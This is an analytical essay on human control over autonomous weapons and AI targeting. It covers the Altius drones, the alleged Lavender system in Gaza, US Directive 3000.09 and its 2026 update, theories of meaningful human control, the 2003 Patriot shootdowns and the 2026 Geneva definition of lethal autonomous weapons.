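Users can also operate a drone with less autonomy than it is capable of. Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 run on the company's Lattice software, which lets several drones recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack under one person's command. According to Just Security, they could plausibly count as autonomous weapons by some measures, but if operators approve each attack, as Anduril's chief executive has said, the Altius is in practice semi-autonomous.

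Just Security attributes this restraint to both the system's design and standard operating procedure. The distinction matters because a unit under pressure cannot easily dispense with approval if the drone physically cannot arm itself without a signal from the operator. A commander can quickly drop approval that is only a menu option or a rule in a manual, perhaps with good reason, when jamming blocks the signal.

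Armed forces often review a weapon once and then keep it for decades. Small Wars Journal argues that this approach suits drones poorly, because a software update or a new sensor can expand a drone's abilities a week after the review. A brigade might launch an Altius that looks identical to the one reviewers approved but belongs to a different class.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most serious allegations about AI in Gaza concern Lavender, which is software for identifying people, not a weapon. Yuval Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Aircraft then bombed many of these people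 at home.

According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% had the suspected affiliation, and gave sweeping approval to use the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. Officers also said the army was prepared to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

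If the sample was representative, the system misidentified about 3,700 of the 37,000 people as militants. Checking that each person was male would have caught few of these errors, because a man misidentified as a militant would still pass. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

The Israeli military denied most of this in a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database in Gaza* (2024). The military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It said that its analysts had to examine each target independently, and that its procedures required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike.

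The two accounts contradict each other about what the software does. They conflict less about the review, because the officers described what they did and the military described what its rules required. The rules could require an independent examination even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on it. Six anonymous officers can't establish how common this was across an army, but the existence of the rule doesn't show that people followed it.

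People rather than the software also allegedly made some of the most consequential choices, including what score was high enough, how many civilian deaths to accept and whether to strike homes. If the allegations are true, even a list with no errors would have led to a great many civilian deaths.

### A hurried approval or a tightly bounded weapon

An officer who approves a strike on someone Lavender has marked doesn't necessarily have more control than one who launches a radar-hunting munition that nobody can recall, although the usual labels put a human "in the loop" only in the first case. Approval is useful to the extent that it stops bad proposals. If software proposes *N* targets, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, then the reviewer approves *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong targets. With 1,000 proposals and a 10% error rate, a reviewer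 who catches one error in ten approves 90 wrong targets, while one who catches nine in ten approves 10, even though a person approves every strike in both cases.

A 20-second check by someone who knows little beyond what the screen shows probably has a low *c*, and automation bias may lower it further. An officer who sends a radar-hunting munition into an empty valley for an hour doesn't approve individual strikes, but she probably has more control over whether the weapon hits the right target than the person doing the 20-second check, because she has had time to study the valley and few objects in it could be mistaken for the radar.

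Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor, defends bounded weapons of this kind in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). He argues that commanders can meet their legal duties without anyone watching at the moment of attack if they confine a drone to places where they expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to make sure of this. On this view, the debate about Libya should have focused on whether the drone could be used lawfully and whether its users deployed it lawfully, rather than on whether a robot had killed someone.

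The current Kargu has a range of 10 km, according to STM, so it could in principle reach anything in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. A commander who wants to know what is in the search area would have to set much tighter bounds. She could still be wrong about what is there, as the officers at Kunduz were when they confidently misidentified a compound.

Tight bounds are also much less useful when the targets are people. Keeping civilians out of the area doesn't protect a soldier who is unconscious or trying to surrender. Nasu accepts this, and notes that it may have mattered in Libya, where the drones were pursuing retreating troops. He thinks that knowingly using a system that can't spare such people may amount to ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids. A person watching live video might notice that a soldier was helpless, but an officer who takes 20 seconds to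 approve a name on a list probably wouldn't, so that kind of approval doesn't protect these soldiers either.

The army also seems to have chosen to hurry its approvals of Lavender's targets. A Phalanx crew has only seconds because a missile is approaching, but a suspected junior militant asleep at home is rarely about to attack anyone. The army could have spent an hour on each name if it had accepted fewer strikes. More time and independent information would make such approvals more meaningful. For a radar munition behind heavy jamming, a person may not be able to approve each strike, and the realistic alternatives are to limit its search or not to launch it.

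### One drone under four orders

Suppose a brigade has a quadcopter that can recognise trucks, and a commander wants to destroy the trucks supplying an enemy position. Without changing the drone, she could give any of these orders:

| Order | US class | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a truck and steer the drone into it | Semi-autonomous | Video and steering commands up to impact |
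| Mark a truck and let the drone finish if the link fails | Semi-autonomous | A record of the marking, made before the link failed |
| Let the drone attack any truck unless the operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | A working link, with no target marked by the operator |
| Switch off the radio and search the road for an hour | Autonomous | The settings loaded before launch |

All four look the same to the driver of the truck. An inspector who took the drone apart would learn what it could do and so place it in the last class, though its users might never have given that order. A rule against possessing drones with the capability would be easier to check, but it would also cover drones whose users always keep a person in charge. It would still be hard to enforce, because the relevant part is software that a user can delete before an inspection and restore afterwards.

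Enforcing a rule about how weapons are used depends on records, most of which belong to the side that carried out the attack. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. The explosion usually destroys the drone's memory as well. Armies could reduce this problem by saving the drone's settings, software version and search area before launch, in an unalterable record kept on the ground. This would help investigators only if the army gave them access to the records.

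The most useful record of human approvals may be a simple log of when the system displayed each target, what the officer opened and when the officer approved the strike. With that log, a reviewer can tell a 20-second glance from an independent examination. Such logs could do much to settle the conflicting accounts that the officers and the Israeli military give of the checks on Lavender's targets.

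## US Directive 3000.09 and the test of human judgment

The US Department of Defense tries to settle before any strike which weapons its forces may have and how they may use them, mainly through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Because the directive is a policy rather than a statute, the department can waive or rewrite it. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026.

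Much of Directive 3000.09 is a procedure for approving weapons that attack with nobody in the loop, though people often wrongly describe it as a ban on autonomous weapons or a rule that a person must approve every strike. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for Congress, US policy prohibits neither developing nor using lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Pentagon officials have added to the confusion. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one of them claims that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous capabilities. That may be true of what US forces have done so far, but the directive does not require it.

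### From proposal to fielding

If the US Army wanted to build the radar-hunting munition that nobody can call back, it would first have to classify the weapon. The munition picks its own target after launch, so it is an autonomous weapon system. Such weapons need approval from senior officials unless an exemption applies.

The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects arriving very fast or in large numbers, which covers Phalanx. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review either, provided they have no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously. Some examples show where the boundaries lie:

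| Proposed weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting munition that nobody can recall | Yes | Autonomous, lethal and meant for attack |
| The same munition, limited to a radar that an officer has picked | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| A munition that can switch between those two modes | Yes | One of its modes is autonomous |
| Phalanx with an operator watching | No | Defends a crewed ship against missiles |
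| Drone that finds radars by itself and only jams them | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Supervised gun that fires by itself at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only objects as targets |

The department therefore doesn't forbid autonomous weapons that find and attack people, but senior officials have to approve each type. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that meets the department's standard of human judgment. The exemption for defences is somewhat worrying because Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify, and Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The case for the exemption is that these weapons protect people from attacks too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and that armed forces have decades of experience with them.

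The radar-hunting munition does not qualify for an exemption. It needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, which usually starts once engineers have a preliminary design. These officials must review the design and plans and be satisfied, for example, that the munition's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to everything that isn't a target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

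The munition needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The officials should now have evidence instead of plans. They verify that crews have shown they can use the munition with appropriate care, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended, and that someone will notice if conditions change in ways that could make it fail. "Fielding" means any operational use, so the Army couldn't avoid this approval by calling the munition a prototype.

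Most of this dates from 2012. The 2023 version grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to support the reviewers. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it made a vague process usable without imposing major new limits. Before the rewrite, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. Perhaps nobody wanted a weapon that required it, or the prospect of an unclear review discouraged people from proposing one.

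### Testing, time and area

Testers have to try weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. For the radar-hunting munition, the tests would include decoys that copy a missile radar's pulses, crews who switch their radar off when they hear a drone, and weather radars whose signals resemble a missile radar's.

The directive gives no maximum error rate. The Department of Defense says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. This is reasonable, since a munition that never attacked would be safe but have no military use. Reviewers must therefore decide what is acceptable, and they are supposed to demand more evidence where a mistake would do more harm.

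Strong evidence requires many trials. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the Army would need 300 trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that the munition goes wrong less than 1% of the time, and 3,000 to show less than 0.1%. It is unlikely to fire 3,000 live munitions in tests. The department tells testers to use simulation whenever feasible to check new software, but a simulated valley contains only the decoys and civilians that its designers thought to include.

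Software updates can also make old tests irrelevant, so testers must check after each change that critical safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. This rule addresses the worry that an update could turn an approved drone into a different weapon a week later, but how well it works depends largely on who decides that a change is substantial. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval only if the service that owns the weapon asks.

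The directive also covers the area and duration of the search, which many definitions of autonomous weapons omit. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A munition that can't communicate with its operator must end the attack in that case.

A munition can't easily stay within an area if its position estimate is inaccurate. Suppose jamming blocks satellite navigation, and the munition's estimate drifts by up to 2 km per hour. After 30 minutes, it could be 1 km outside the area while its software still places it inside. The Army would have to program a smaller area to allow for this error, or make the munition crash when its estimate became too inaccurate.

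However, the directive sets no upper limit on the area or time. If a commander intends a munition to search a whole province for two days, and it does, the attack is consistent with her intentions. Whether she should have intended this depends on the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and the department's standard of human judgment.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" asks for

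The directive requires a weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The use of force covers more than each individual shot, so people can exercise this judgment before launch. An officer who studies a valley, chooses the type of radar to target and sets a one-hour limit may have exercised enough judgment, even though she never sees the radar that the munition hits.

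The accompanying rules require controls that trained operators can easily understand and a display that makes clear which actions the operators perform and which the system performs. These requirements would have helped in 2003, when a Patriot officer ordered crews to make their launchers ready without realising that the system would then fire by itself. The services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise this judgment.

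But the department doesn't specify how much a commander must know about the search area, how recent her information must be, or how many attacks a single decision can cover. It also doesn't require that people be able to stop every weapon after launch. Just Security reports that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the surroundings.

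There is a good argument for this flexibility. A rule that a person must approve every shot would disable Phalanx exactly when a ship needs it. Yet a 20-second glance at a name on a screen, like the checks Israeli officers described to +972 Magazine, would satisfy the same rule. Letting reviewers consider what human judgment a particular weapon needs may work better than requiring approval for every shot.

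The weakness is that outsiders can't see how the reviewers use this freedom. "Reasonable care" is also a vague standard, but people learn what it means over time because courts publish their decisions, while the Pentagon doesn't publish its reviews. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons under review. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

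Just Security says the "natural reading" of the directive is that the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the department hasn't directly said so. The text doesn't support that reading, because it explains how officials would authorise such a weapon, not whether they have. They could have approved none or several without saying so. Secrecy about a weapon's sensors is justified, because an enemy could use the details to fool the weapon. Publishing the number and outcomes of reviews each year would reveal much less.

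### Waivers

If there is an "urgent military need", any of the senior officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires.

The waiver applies only to the senior reviews. The duties to test the weapon, carry out a legal review and allow appropriate human judgment appear elsewhere in the directive and remain in force. But during the senior reviews, officials outside the service that wants the weapon check that the service has met those duties. With a waiver, the service may still test the weapon thoroughly, but fewer people would be in a position to object if it didn't.

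For some weapons this may be a sensible trade-off. If an enemy suddenly fielded drones that existing defences couldn't stop, soldiers might die before officials finished the paperwork. But a need could stay "urgent" for years, and an exception meant for one emergency could become the normal way to get a weapon into use.

Congress has shown some interest in waivers of the directive. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* under the title "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". Such notifications usually go to congressional committees, so the public may still not find out about a waiver.

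### When a tank formation stops being the chosen target

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the easiest way to avoid senior review, so it matters which targets count as selected by an operator. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. If a brigade sends a drone swarm at a formation seen 20 minutes earlier and the tanks have since scattered, the case falls between these two. The brigade selected particular tanks, but the drones may be able to recognise only the type when they arrive.

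The operator's choice still applies after the tanks scatter, even to 5 km apart, if a scout drone has followed each one since the operator picked the formation and passes their positions to the swarm. The difficulty starts when the scout loses track of them, because the swarm then has to search for tanks and guess which ones belonged to the formation.

How good the guess is depends mostly on time. Suppose *N* tanks scatter in all directions at speed *v*. After time *t* they could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π*v*²*t*². If the area also contains *d* other objects per square kilometre that look like tanks to the drones, including wrecks and tanks from other units, the expected number of these is *d* × π*v*²*t*². The share of matching objects that belong to the formation is then roughly

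*N* / (*N* + *d*π*v*²*t*²).

If ten tanks move at 15 km/h and there is one other tank-like object per 20 square kilometres, the ten tanks make up 98% of the tank-like objects in the search area after 4 minutes, 72% after 20 minutes and 22% after an hour. These inputs are invented, and real tanks follow roads and tree lines, but the share would still fall at an increasing rate at first, because the search area grows with the square of the time.

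The Department of Defense's rule for homing missiles offers a rough guide, because it depends on how likely the seeker is to detect only the chosen targets. By analogy, a swarm could probably still count as attacking the chosen formation if it arrives after 4 minutes, but not after an hour. The department gives no figure that would settle whether a swarm arriving after 20 minutes counts.

The most workable reading is that a group of tanks remains selected as long as something more than their type connects each tank to the operator's choice. That could be an unbroken track, or the tanks' location on an isolated plateau with no other vehicles. Once the drones would attack any tank of the right model, they are attacking a type, which the department says is not a specific target group.

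If a commander expects the tanks to scatter and means the swarm to destroy any tank within 5 km, she has ordered a search of an area for a type of target, as the officer with the radar-hunting munition did. She may well be entitled to order this, since an enemy tank is a lawful target whichever battalion it belongs to. But she needs a weapon that officials have approved for this use, and she has to consider what else is within 5 km, such as a school where one of the tanks might take cover.

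The question also has to be settled before the drones launch. If the developers intended the software to resume searching after it loses its targets, the swarm has an autonomous mode and should have gone through the senior review. If not, the drones have to request operator input or end the engagement. Combatant commanders may not use a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, so the brigade can't allow the search just because the original plan failed.

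The drawback is that when jamming prevents the drones from requesting permission, the brigade loses the use of the swarm and the tanks survive, perhaps to kill its soldiers the next day. That is a good reason to seek approval for a swarm that can search, but it doesn't make the search semi-autonomous. Just Security calls it unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the searching drones broke the law. The case for holding her responsible seems fairly strong if she knew the tanks could scatter in 20 minutes and that the drones would keep looking.

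### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how US forces choose targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and, in a report carried by NDTV, quoted a new chapter on the future. The chapter anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Asked for comment, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets.

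The two statements don't strictly conflict, because one is about a possible future and the other about the present. The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply them. It does not approve any weapon, so a completely autonomous one would still have to go through the directive's reviews unless it was exempt or had a waiver.

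Trump ordered the update to the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defense secretary 90 days to issue it and requires a review every year. The update is meant to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must also fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers. In a January memorandum on AI, the Pentagon had already implied that it would reassess earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

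Trump's memorandum doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep the phrase, define it or drop it. The memorandum does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out a munition that nobody can recall after launch, while a looser one would allow it if engineers could correct the software before the next launch.

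The deadline was 3 September 2026. As of early December, the department had not published an updated text or publicly announced that it had finished one or needed more time. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without releasing it publicly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version therefore remains the latest public one.

US Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter asking how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing US troops. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an allied country would restrict or withdraw US access to its bases or airspace. This objection is useful because it doesn't depend on any view about the ethics of machines that kill. Even a government that wants as many autonomous weapons as possible has reason to test whether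 an enemy can manipulate which targets the weapons attack.

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to buy many more drones. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

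A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo in which the team's leaders aim for a first working version by 1 October 2027. They planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of 2026 and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. A new unified command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate powers he already has if Congress didn't act.

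The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly and in large numbers. This need not conflict with the directive, because many of those systems will be unarmed or remotely piloted and won't need senior review. But if even a few dozen types a year have an autonomous mode, relying on the same few senior officials to review them will delay approvals. The department could add reviewers, approve families of similar weapons together, widen the exemptions or use waivers more often. Wider exemptions or more waivers would be quicker, but would remove the independent check from the weapons that need it most.

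### Whether targeting software is a weapon

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should change what counts as an autonomous weapon. They say people still picture a drone or munition, although the decision to strike increasingly happens in software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns weapons. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or a program that commands one.

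Suppose a program receives video from 30 scout drones, recognises vehicles, and sends the position of each one to the nearest armed drone, which flies there and explodes. Someone who reviewed the armed drone and the program separately would see a simple weapon that flies to a given position and software with no warhead, and could miss that together they find and destroy vehicles that no person has chosen.

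The directive arguably covers this arrangement. The armed drones can't be semi-autonomous, because that class requires an operator to have selected the targets, and here the program selected them. A weapon system can also consist of separate parts, as Patriot does with its radar, computers and launchers, and one of the exemptions mentions networked defences located away from the base they protect.

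But the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons, and a company could describe the program as decision support. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz defended the cyber exclusion by saying that other policies already governed cyber systems. That defence is weaker for targeting software if no other policy requires anyone to test the program and the drones together. Revising the directive to cover such combinations explicitly would be a modest change and would close this gap.

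Bondar and Mande go further and would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Taken literally, this covers programs that schedule fuel deliveries or forecast the weather, since both can affect whether a strike happens. Senior officials who had to review all of these would have little time for the ones that choose targets. The definition also depends on what software can do, so it might cover an Altius whose operator approves every attack.

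The paper also supports the change partly so that the US military can adopt autonomy faster, and it warns that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Elsewhere it says that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", and that Russia has only come closest. The argument for moving quickly depends on which of these claims is right, though the argument for reviewing software does not.

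Even a definition limited to selecting and engaging would miss software like Lavender. If the Israeli officers' accounts are accurate, Lavender had a large influence on who died, but a person approved each strike, so the software didn't engage anyone by itself. A review of such software would have to test the people as well as the program, for example by inserting targets known to be wrong among its proposals and counting how many the officers reject. The directive's rules on displays and training cover the operators of weapons as well as the weapons themselves, but they wouldn't apply to a database that only supplies names.

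## Meaningful human control, from the 2013 proposal to the 2026 Geneva text

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons. Any government can claim human control of some kind, since people build and launch every weapon. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control in name only. Campaigners gave the example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. The person fires every shot without knowing what the weapon will hit or why.

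*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) summarises Article 36's three requirements. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason for treating any specific object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

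An officer who sends a radar-hunting munition into a valley starts the attack with a positive act, and a court could hold her accountable for it. It is harder to judge whether her information is adequate, because before launch she knows only that the object the munition hits will match a pattern of radar pulses. Weapons that search for their own targets can meet the standard if such a match counts as a reason for attacking a specific object, but most of them fail if it doesn't.

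### Two fuller accounts

Horowitz and Scharre looked at how armed forces already use weapons and asked what the accepted cases have in common. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have seconds to decide. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on staff who chose it days earlier. They argue that control is meaningful in both cases, and they propose three conditions:

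- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers, testers and trainers have done what is needed for operators to control the weapon effectively.

These conditions allow a weapon that nobody can recall, provided its users understand how it behaves and where it is likely to fail. They also don't require any one person to know everything about an attack. The pilot may rely on the staff's choice of target, but each of them is responsible for their own part.

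In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven started from theories of moral responsibility. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea that people control what they do if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. In this sense, whether a driver is in control depends on whether they would brake if a child ran out, even if no child ever does.

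Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions from this. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The system can include operators and procedures as well as the machine. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

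One way to check tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and ask whether the weapon would behave differently. If a munition would still dive at the radar after its crew parked it beside a clinic, the munition isn't tracking the commander's reasons for protecting civilians. In a valley without buildings, the crew couldn't get the radar to a clinic within the hour, so a crude munition might track her reasons well enough there but badly in a town.

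The tracking condition doesn't require a person to be present at the moment of attack. In principle, a machine that responded reliably to civilians, surrender and the purpose of the mission could meet it better than a hurried officer. A human crew also doesn't guarantee that a system tracks the right reasons. The crew that attacked the Kunduz hospital did so even though they could see that nobody was attacking the convoy they were supposedly defending.

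### The Patriot shootdowns under both accounts

In 2003, Patriot missiles killed the crew of a British Tornado after the computer misclassified their aircraft. Days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot after an officer readied his launchers without realising they would fire.

The crew that shot down the Tornado made a conscious decision, so Horowitz and Scharre's first condition was at least partly met. Whether the second was met is arguable. The crew believed a missile was coming at them, and self-defence against a missile is lawful, but almost everything they knew came from the computer, which was wrong. The third condition was clearly not met, since the classification criteria were too broad and the Army had trained crews to trust them. In the Navy pilot's case, even the first condition was not met, because nobody decided to fire at that moment. Horowitz and Scharre cite the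 shootdowns as a real example of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon hits the wrong target and perhaps nobody is responsible.

Judged by tracking, the fault lay in the system as a whole. Commanders wanted to destroy Iraqi missiles and spare their own aircraft. The battery could spare friendly aircraft mainly by recognizing the coded signal they return. The Tornado's equipment did not return the signal, so the battery treated the aircraft much as it would have treated an enemy missile. In the later shootdown, the officer wanted to prepare and wait, but this had no effect on what the launchers did.

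It is harder to say whether anyone met the tracing condition. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but he didn't know what his order would do, so the reprimand seems aimed at the wrong level. The officials who chose the crews' training and decided to return to the automatic mode were better placed to understand the risk, particularly as Hawley had urged caution in 1992. But perhaps none of them could have foreseen how broad criteria, missing codes and a failed transponder would combine. To meet the condition, the Army would have had to assign someone to find this out before the war.

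Horowitz and Scharre's conditions are easier to turn into a checklist than tracking is, but tracking is better at catching faults that no operator could have noticed. No weapon or soldier responds to every relevant reason, so anyone applying tracking still has to decide which reasons matter most and how reliably the system must respond to them.

### Vagueness, older weapons and the word "control"

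Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Article 36 accepted that "appropriate" or "necessary" could replace "meaningful", which suggests that the adjective alone doesn't settle hard cases. Defenders of the phrase can reply that it names a requirement for states to define, and that commanders already apply the proportionality rule, which sets no numerical threshold. The phrase also rules out control by a person who simply presses a button to fire whenever a light bulb comes on.

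The hard cases fall between that person and a commander who has studied a target for weeks. An Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds checking each person marked by Lavender. That check would probably fail Horowitz and Scharre's second condition, because it told him little more than the target's sex. The charge of vagueness is strong against the bare phrase, but adding conditions weakens it. "Enough" information is still a matter of judgment, and a commander may not know whether yesterday's photographs of the valley are recent enough.

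Another objection is that the standard demands more than existing weapons allow. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Since almost every weapon in history fails this test, it can't identify what is new about autonomy.

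The academics can fairly answer that a rock lands almost at once. Someone walking at 5 km/h moves about 40 metres during the 30 seconds that an artillery shell might be in the air, but 15 km during a munition's three-hour search. The longer the weapon is active, the more can change after the commander last looked, and the more useful a recall signal becomes. A rule could therefore require either a means of recall or an area limit that tightens as the search gets longer, without restricting artillery.

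Horowitz and Scharre also ask what the standard is for. Some people see meaningful human control as a way to make sure that attacks comply with existing law. Others want it to be a separate legal principle, so that a weapon without it would be unlawful even if it could obey every existing rule. Supporters of a separate principle mention problems that they think would remain even if a weapon complied with existing law. These are accountability when a weapon fails, the risk that one failure will lead to many wrongful attacks, and the view that weighing human lives is a moral task that people should do themselves. The first two are practical worries that an army might share. The third is persuasive only if one thinks a human decision matters even when it doesn't lead to better results.

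The United States prefers "judgment" to "control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that US delegations in Geneva have consistently opposed fixed wording such as "meaningful human control". There is a good case for their preference, because a commander doesn't steer a shell or a platoon. The law requires her to judge whether the target is military and whether the civilian harm would be excessive, but "control" can suggest that she must operate the weapon throughout. Hepworth and colleagues raise a similar objection and propose "command" instead.

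But judgment isn't enough if the weapon doesn't do what the person decided. The Patriot officer decided to wait, and a launcher fired anyway. Control without judgment isn't enough either, as the light-bulb example shows. The two words, both of which diplomats in Geneva eventually adopted, are best understood as separate requirements, one about how well a person decides and the other about whether the decision determines what happens.

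### The definition agreed in Geneva

The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to write "elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for possible rules that don't bind anyone yet. It adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September 2026. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and the meeting ended early on Saturday.

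The definition of LAWS changed several times. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, an earlier draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention, and whether to add "identify" was among the most debated issues of the week. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, added the word and covered weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

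Each function added to a definition can narrow it, because a weapon has to perform all of them to qualify. If a scout drone identifies vehicles and an armed drone attacks them, someone might argue that neither is an autonomous weapon. The December draft largely prevented this argument by referring to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. It would have covered linked targeting software and drones, which the US directive doesn't clearly address.

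Hours before the adoption, the chair read out how the group understood its definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Without this reading, a government might have claimed that a munition designed to wreck radars fell outside the definition, because the agreed wording, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, mentions loss of life. The December draft had dealt with this problem by stating that a weapon still counts if its user only damages objects.

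A definition based on capability is also harder to avoid by promising restraint. It would seem to cover a quadcopter that can search a road for trucks, even if its operators always mark each truck by hand. This breadth is less of a problem in a definition than in a ban on possession, because the rules attached to a definition can vary by use.

The definition excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets". The chair recorded that this means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the machine picks doesn't qualify. This exclusion is close to the Pentagon's rule on specific target groups and, like that rule, doesn't settle the case of the scattered tank formation. It also fits awkwardly with a test based on capability, because whether people have chosen the group depends on how they use the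 weapon in a given attack.

### What the experts dropped and kept

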